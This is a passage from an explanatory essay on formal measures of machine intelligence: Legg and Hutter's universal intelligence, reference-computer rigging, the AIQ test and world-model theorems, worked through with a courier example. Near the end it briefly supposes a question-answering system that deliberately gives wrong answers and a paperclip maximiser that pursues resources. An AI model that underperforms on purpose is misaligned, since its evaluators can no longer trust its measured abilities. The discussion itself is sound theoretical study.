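w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4w

The short-road courier is therefore ahead only if w is below 0.25. Nothing about the couriers or the roads determines whether it should be. (If we first rescale both goals to their attainable ranges, the threshold moves to 0.5.)

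Measures of general intelligence extend this average to a very large number of goals, often infinitely many, so they need a rule for choosing the weights.

### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards never total more than 1. They call their measure universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A computable environment can involve chance, because the program only has to calculate the probabilities.

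Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. IQ tests reward the same preference. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gets a mark for answering 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

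This habit sometimes ends badly, as in an example from Legg and Hutter. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds a sensible person is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That person does better in this environment, but the environment gets less weight in the combined score because a game with a hidden exception takes longer to describe than the same game without one.

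An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment that always gives full reward is easy, because any behaviour is perfect there. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, doubts that simple environments should count most. Occam's razor applies to answers, but the programs that define environments are questions, and longer programs tend to pose harder ones. However, if the weights of infinitely many environments have a finite total, they must eventually shrink towards zero.

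A small difference in program length can change which agent scores higher. Suppose the only two environments are our two parcel goals, written as rewards. If the program for Goal 1 is two bits shorter than the one for Goal 2, Goal 1 gets 80% of the weight and the long-road courier scores higher. If it is two bits longer, Goal 1 gets 20% and the short-road courier scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.68.

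Legg and Hutter check their formula against a series of agents. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is just one fairly complex environment. They argue that a basic learner would score higher than Deep Blue. This learner records the average reward that followed each action after each observation, then takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A learner that remembers two steps should do even better, since it can discover that a game gives rewards only for alternating between two buttons.

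A learner that also plans two steps ahead can use a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in step k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in step k earns 2^(−k). Resting for the first two steps earns about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. Agents that consider only the next reward mostly stay at the bottom.

AIXI has the highest possible score, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. They don't know how well a human would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

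### Separate weights for goals and environments

Goertzel wanted a measure that was closer to humans and practical AI systems, which are general in some ways and specialised in others. Pragmatic general intelligence therefore lets the evaluator choose the weights:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π; μ, g, T)

The sum covers every combination of environment μ, goal g and time interval T. Each environment has weight ν(μ), and each goal has weight γ(g, μ) in that environment. V is the expected goal-achievement introduced earlier, and τ is 1 for suitable intervals and 0 for all others.

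Because γ depends on the environment, a goal can matter in one place and not in another. Suppose half the weight goes to the ordinary city, where both parcel goals count equally. The other half goes to a town where the short road always works and every customer is in a hurry, so only Goal 2 counts. We judge each delivery once, after two hours.

| Courier | City | Town | Π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
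| Always short | 0.70 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always long | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Chooses the best road for the goal | 0.85 | 1 | 0.925 |

The third courier can exist here because Goertzel's agents receive their goals.

The formula adds up the results for all suitable intervals, so a goal that we can sensibly judge over ten different lengths of time counts more often than a goal with only one. An evaluator who doesn't want this has to reduce γ to compensate. Goertzel also notes that the sum may not converge.

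A high Π may come from doing fairly well at everything or from doing extremely well at a few heavily weighted goals. Goertzel therefore defines intellectual breadth separately. For each combination of environment, goal and interval, we multiply the agent's achievement by the weights, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

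(Goertzel first divides each achievement by the resources used, which we can ignore if they are always the same.)

With the two parcel goals equally weighted, the short-road courier gets half of the total score from each goal, so the breadth is 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. The long-road courier's shares are 0.625 and 0.375, which gives a breadth of 0.95 bits. The short-road courier is slightly broader but less capable. A courier who scored 0.01 on both goals would also have a breadth of 1 bit, so breadth is informative only alongside a measure of ability.

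Breadth also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the goals. If we list Goal 1 twice and give each copy half its weight, the short-road courier's breadth rises to 1.5 bits, although nothing about the deliveries has changed.

### Changing the agent to suit the goal

The essay that introduced "specific intelligence" does not give agents any goals or rewards. This creates a problem when scores are averaged across goals, because every goal function G has an opposite, 1 − G. A weather vane that scores 0.95 for pointing into the wind scores 0.05 for the opposite goal, so its average is 0.5. Any fixed policy averages 0.5 over any goal and its opposite, so all policies tie if opposite goals always have equal weight.

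The essay solves this by allowing modifications to the agent, from a spoken instruction to a complete redesign. The more a modification changes the agent, the less the result counts. People can usually switch to the opposite goal after a few words, but a weather vane would have to be rebuilt.

1. Measure the agent's score on every goal in every environment.
2. Repeat this after every possible modification of the agent or its environment.
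3. For each goal, put the results in order of the size of the modification, and drop any result that a smaller modification matches or beats.
4. Turn what remains into a function S(m), the best score that a modification of size m or less can achieve.
5. Multiply S(m) by a function w(m) that gives less weight to larger modifications, and integrate.
6. Multiply the result by the importance of the goal, v(G), and add up over all goals.

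As a formula, this is

general intelligence = Σ v(G) · ∫ w(m) · S(m) dm

Suppose a courier normally takes the short road, but will take the long road after reading a 20-character note saying there is no rush. We measure the size of a modification, m, by the number of characters in the note, and use the weight w(m) = k·e^(−km), which has a total of 1. The courier's best score on Goal 1 is 0.7 without the note and 1 with it, so the integral for Goal 1 is 0.7 + 0.3·e^(−20k). On Goal 2 the courier scores 0.7, and no note improves that score.

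If k is 0.01 per character, this courier averages 0.82 over the two goals, higher than the 0.80 of a courier who always takes the long road and ignores notes. Raising k to 0.1 lowers the first courier's average to 0.72 and reverses the order. The choice of k therefore matters as much as the weights of the goals.

Nobody could test every modification, so the essay also describes a practical test for computer programs, which a human could take too. The testers learn what the environments are and roughly what kinds of goals to expect, and they prepare their agents. Then they learn the actual goals. For each goal, they can write anything in a text file that the agent can read, and they can try as many files as they want. The size of the modification is the size of the file. An evaluator repeats each attempt often enough to estimate the expected score, applies an exponentially decreasing w, and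 averages over the goals.

This version measures how well an agent uses information. An ordinary computer that runs any program in the file could do well at many goals, but it would need a long file for each. A system that understands English might need only one sentence. The agent corresponds to the reference computer in Kolmogorov complexity, and the file corresponds to the program.

The result also depends on how good the testers are at writing instructions. If they try hundreds of files, the best average will be partly due to luck, so the evaluator should retest the winning file on fresh runs.

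### Rigging the reference computer

The evaluator still influences the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula by choosing the reference computer, because K depends on that choice. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but the weights are powers of two, so a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024.

Hibbard proved that the choice of reference computer can make nearly all of an agent's score come from one environment. For any environment μ and any small number ε, there is a reference computer on which every agent π has a universal intelligence between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

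The proof builds the computer so that it simulates μ when it reads the one-bit program "1", which gives μ a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with one to n zeros followed by a 1 never produce anything. An ordinary program runs only with n + 1 zeros in front of it, so if n is 10, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048.

If μ is the Goal 2 delivery, the short-road courier scores at least 0.35 and the long-road courier at most 0.3005. If μ is the Goal 1 delivery, the long-road courier scores about 0.5 and the short-road courier about 0.35. The evaluator can therefore decide which courier scores higher by choosing the computer.

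Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that even AIXI can score close to 0 under some reference computers. They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. If a reference computer gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

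A related construction can give any computable policy a score near the maximum. The reference computer gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but sends it to hell, where it never gets any reward, at the first deviation. With suitable weights, even a policy of doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like. If AIXI uses such a computer for its own beliefs, it will also do nothing, because acting could lead to hell, unless it expects doing nothing to bring almost no reward. An evaluator with a more ordinary reference computer could then give this AIXI a score close to the minimum.

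If only a fixed number of steps matters, one can choose a reference computer on which all policies get the same score. Every program for this computer begins with a string of bits, one for each step, which the computer uses to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all such strings, the score doesn't depend on what the agent does.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy is strictly worse than another in the class of all computable environments. If one policy does better than another in some environment, there is a different environment where it does worse. For example, for either policy, there is an environment that rewards it forever and punishes the other from the point where they first differ. So without weights on the environments, we can't even conclude that AIXI is better than an agent that does nothing.

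Giving equal weight to environments with the same number of states doesn't solve the problem. Hibbard did this for finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Suppose a courier must choose between two new roads every day, and every possible combination of good and bad roads has equal weight. Tomorrow's left-hand road is good in half of the combinations that fit the courier's experience so far and bad in the other half, so that experience doesn't help the courier choose.

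Hibbard points out that the physical universe probably never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can learn from experience only because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure of intelligence therefore has to give more weight to environments whose past helps predict their future.

### Is there a natural computer?

Legg and Hutter knew the choice of reference computer could affect the ranking. They suggested limiting the computer's complexity, and expected that switching between simple computers would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also thought the ranking of their simple learners was not very sensitive to natural choices of computer.

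Defining "natural" precisely has proved difficult. Markus Müller tried to assign each computer a probability based on how easily other computers can simulate it, but Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen computer and a standard one, but choosing the standard raises the same problem.

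It might not exclude the bad computers either. In Leike and Hutter's construction, running the standard computer on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits if ε is 1/1,000. The translation in the other direction must include a description of the favoured policy, which is very short for "do nothing".

Hibbard suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the combined score, and the numbers help agents recognise when situations are similar. The evaluator still chooses the language, but a familiar language is harder to rig without anyone noticing.

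Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence is a number of bits, so changing the reference computer shifts it by at most a constant. If the constant is 100 bits, agents whose scores differ by less than 200 bits could change places, but an agent with a score of a million bits remains far ahead of one with a score of zero. In Legg and Hutter's measure, a 100-bit change is enough to reverse the whole ranking. Kosoy's measure is also based on the single goal that best accounts for the agent's policy, rather than a sum over many goals. It is therefore more robust, but it doesn't measure how many different things an agent can do.

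### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs, treated each as an environment, ran the agent in it and averaged the rewards to get a score they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The average needs no explicit weights because random bits produce a particular short program more often than a particular long one.

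Legg and Veness used a slightly extended version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as their reference computer. In each cycle, the program read the agent's recent actions and produced an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.

One random bit determined whether a program's rewards had their signs reversed. Any agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random, therefore has an expected AIQ of zero. The weather vane's expected AIQ is also zero, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the reversed one.

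Legg and Veness tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was as follows:

- an agent that acted at random
- one that kept track of the average reward for each action but ignored its observations
- three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI

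This was the order they expected. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn. Searching further ahead consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but using more of the past seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

The results were much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the program's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the order of the reward and the observation. But these are small changes, and BF was the only language they tried. They acknowledge that a language built around lists would favour agents good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents good at logic.

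The agents are very simple by current standards, so the test is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a fairly natural reference computer can produce a sensible ranking, but not that all natural reference computers produce the same one.

Simple random environments may also miss much of what people are good at. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested humans and a Q-learning program in small worlds with three, six or nine states, and the humans did no better than the program. Legg and Veness, who cite these experiments, suspect this was because the worlds had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. A reference computer that favoured environments with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would be more realistic, but much harder to build.

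### Agents that want something else

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent collects, so it underestimates a capable agent that doesn't pursue reward. The paperclip machine, for example, would score badly in any environment that rewards making staples. Giving those environments less weight helps only if the evaluator already knows the machine's goal.

One proposal is to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. For instance, a paperclip maker and a staple maker both need energy, and both would benefit from learning to harness the energy of stars. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, performance is averaged over many environments, so an agent can fail once through bad luck and still count as intelligent.

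The proposal still doesn't separate intelligence from goals completely. An agent that wants results quickly will spend little time gathering resources and so look less intelligent than a patient one. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible will score very badly, however cleverly it pursues that goal. An agent that hoards energy for its own sake would score very well, even if it couldn't use the energy for anything else.

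One reader objected that instrumental goals make sense only in games with several moves, because an agent whose whole task is to answer one question has nothing to accumulate for later. The reply was that multi-step tasks matter more in practice. The reply was also that a question-answering system that deliberately gives wrong answers raises the same difficulty as the paperclip machine, because scoring its accuracy would make it look unintelligent. Another reader pointed out that two agents may have equal control over the world but control different parts of it, and that their instrumental goals overlap only when both are very capable. For less capable agents, the evaluator again has to decide how much each kind of control is worth.

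Another suggestion was to measure how wide a range of goals an agent could learn to reach. Under this measure, it is unclear whether a paperclip machine counts as able to reach a world without many paperclips. The machine as a whole would not pursue that outcome, but the same machinery with a different goal might reach it easily. An evaluator can replace the goal and test the rest if the goal is a separate component, though it probably isn't separate in a mouse's brain.

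### What an agent good at many goals must know

A mathematical result suggests that competence at many goals is more than a collection of unrelated skills. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a world model, which is an estimate of how likely each next state of the environment is, given the current state and the agent's action.

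Their agents receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. More complex goals put up to n of these in sequence, or let the agent choose between alternative sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. If the true probability of a transition is P, its policy then determines an estimate whose error is at most

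√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, we extract the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a courier must send 100 parcels by the short road, but must first commit to one of two goals: that more than k of them arrive, or that at most k do. A courier who knows that the road works 70% of the time will commit to "more than k" when k is 50 and to "at most k" when k is 90. By trying different values of k, we can find where the choice switches and infer, from the courier's choices alone, that the road works about 70% of the time.

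For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Long goals are so demanding that even poor performance at them implies a lot of knowledge. For example, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still has a maximum error of 0.06 when n is 1,001.

Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception. To choose between two actions, such an agent needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

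They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the extracted model would be accurate. The model was still fairly accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

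The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of a finite environment whose rules don't change. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. It doesn't apply to a weather vane or a fixed courier, since neither takes instructions.

The proof doesn't require an agent to succeed at every goal. Success at about n well-chosen goals is enough to show that the agent has the information it would need, in principle, to plan for any other goal in that environment. This evidence doesn't depend on how we weight the goals. But an agent may have the information and still plan badly, so a test of general intelligence also needs to measure its scores on the goals.

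### One scale or many?

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind still use universal intelligence to discuss how far AI could develop, though they don't calculate it for any real system. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that extends well beyond humans and ends at AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the point on this continuum where a system roughly matches the median human at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much further along.

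They say a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They argue that the gap between AGI and ASI is so large that they don't need exact thresholds.

Genewein and colleagues agree that the choice of reference computer may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also mention restricting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, although doing this strictly would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. It would be fair to compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training method, or to compare the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same training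 data.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define general intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight all these goals and environments. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about as plausible, will give it a very different number.

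Using humans as the standard doesn't help, in their view, because human abilities are an odd selection too. People learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Criticizing a self-driving car for being bad at chess is a bit like criticizing humans for being worse than dolphins at echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a single number loses much information if different abilities are only weakly correlated. For example, an AI system can do well on an IQ test without having the other abilities that a good result suggests in a human. For the same reason, a mistake that no human would make doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

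This is a strong argument against giving every possible system an exact rank. It is weaker against Genewein and colleagues, who admit that an AI system's abilities may be very uneven compared with a human's. The superintelligence they describe would outperform large groups of experts at virtually every task people care about, so almost any reasonable weights would rank it above them. Weights matter when each system is better at something, as with the short-road and long-road couriers. A courier who chooses the best road for each goal scores 1 on Goal 1 and 0.7 on Goal 2, and no choice of weights puts either of the other two ahead.
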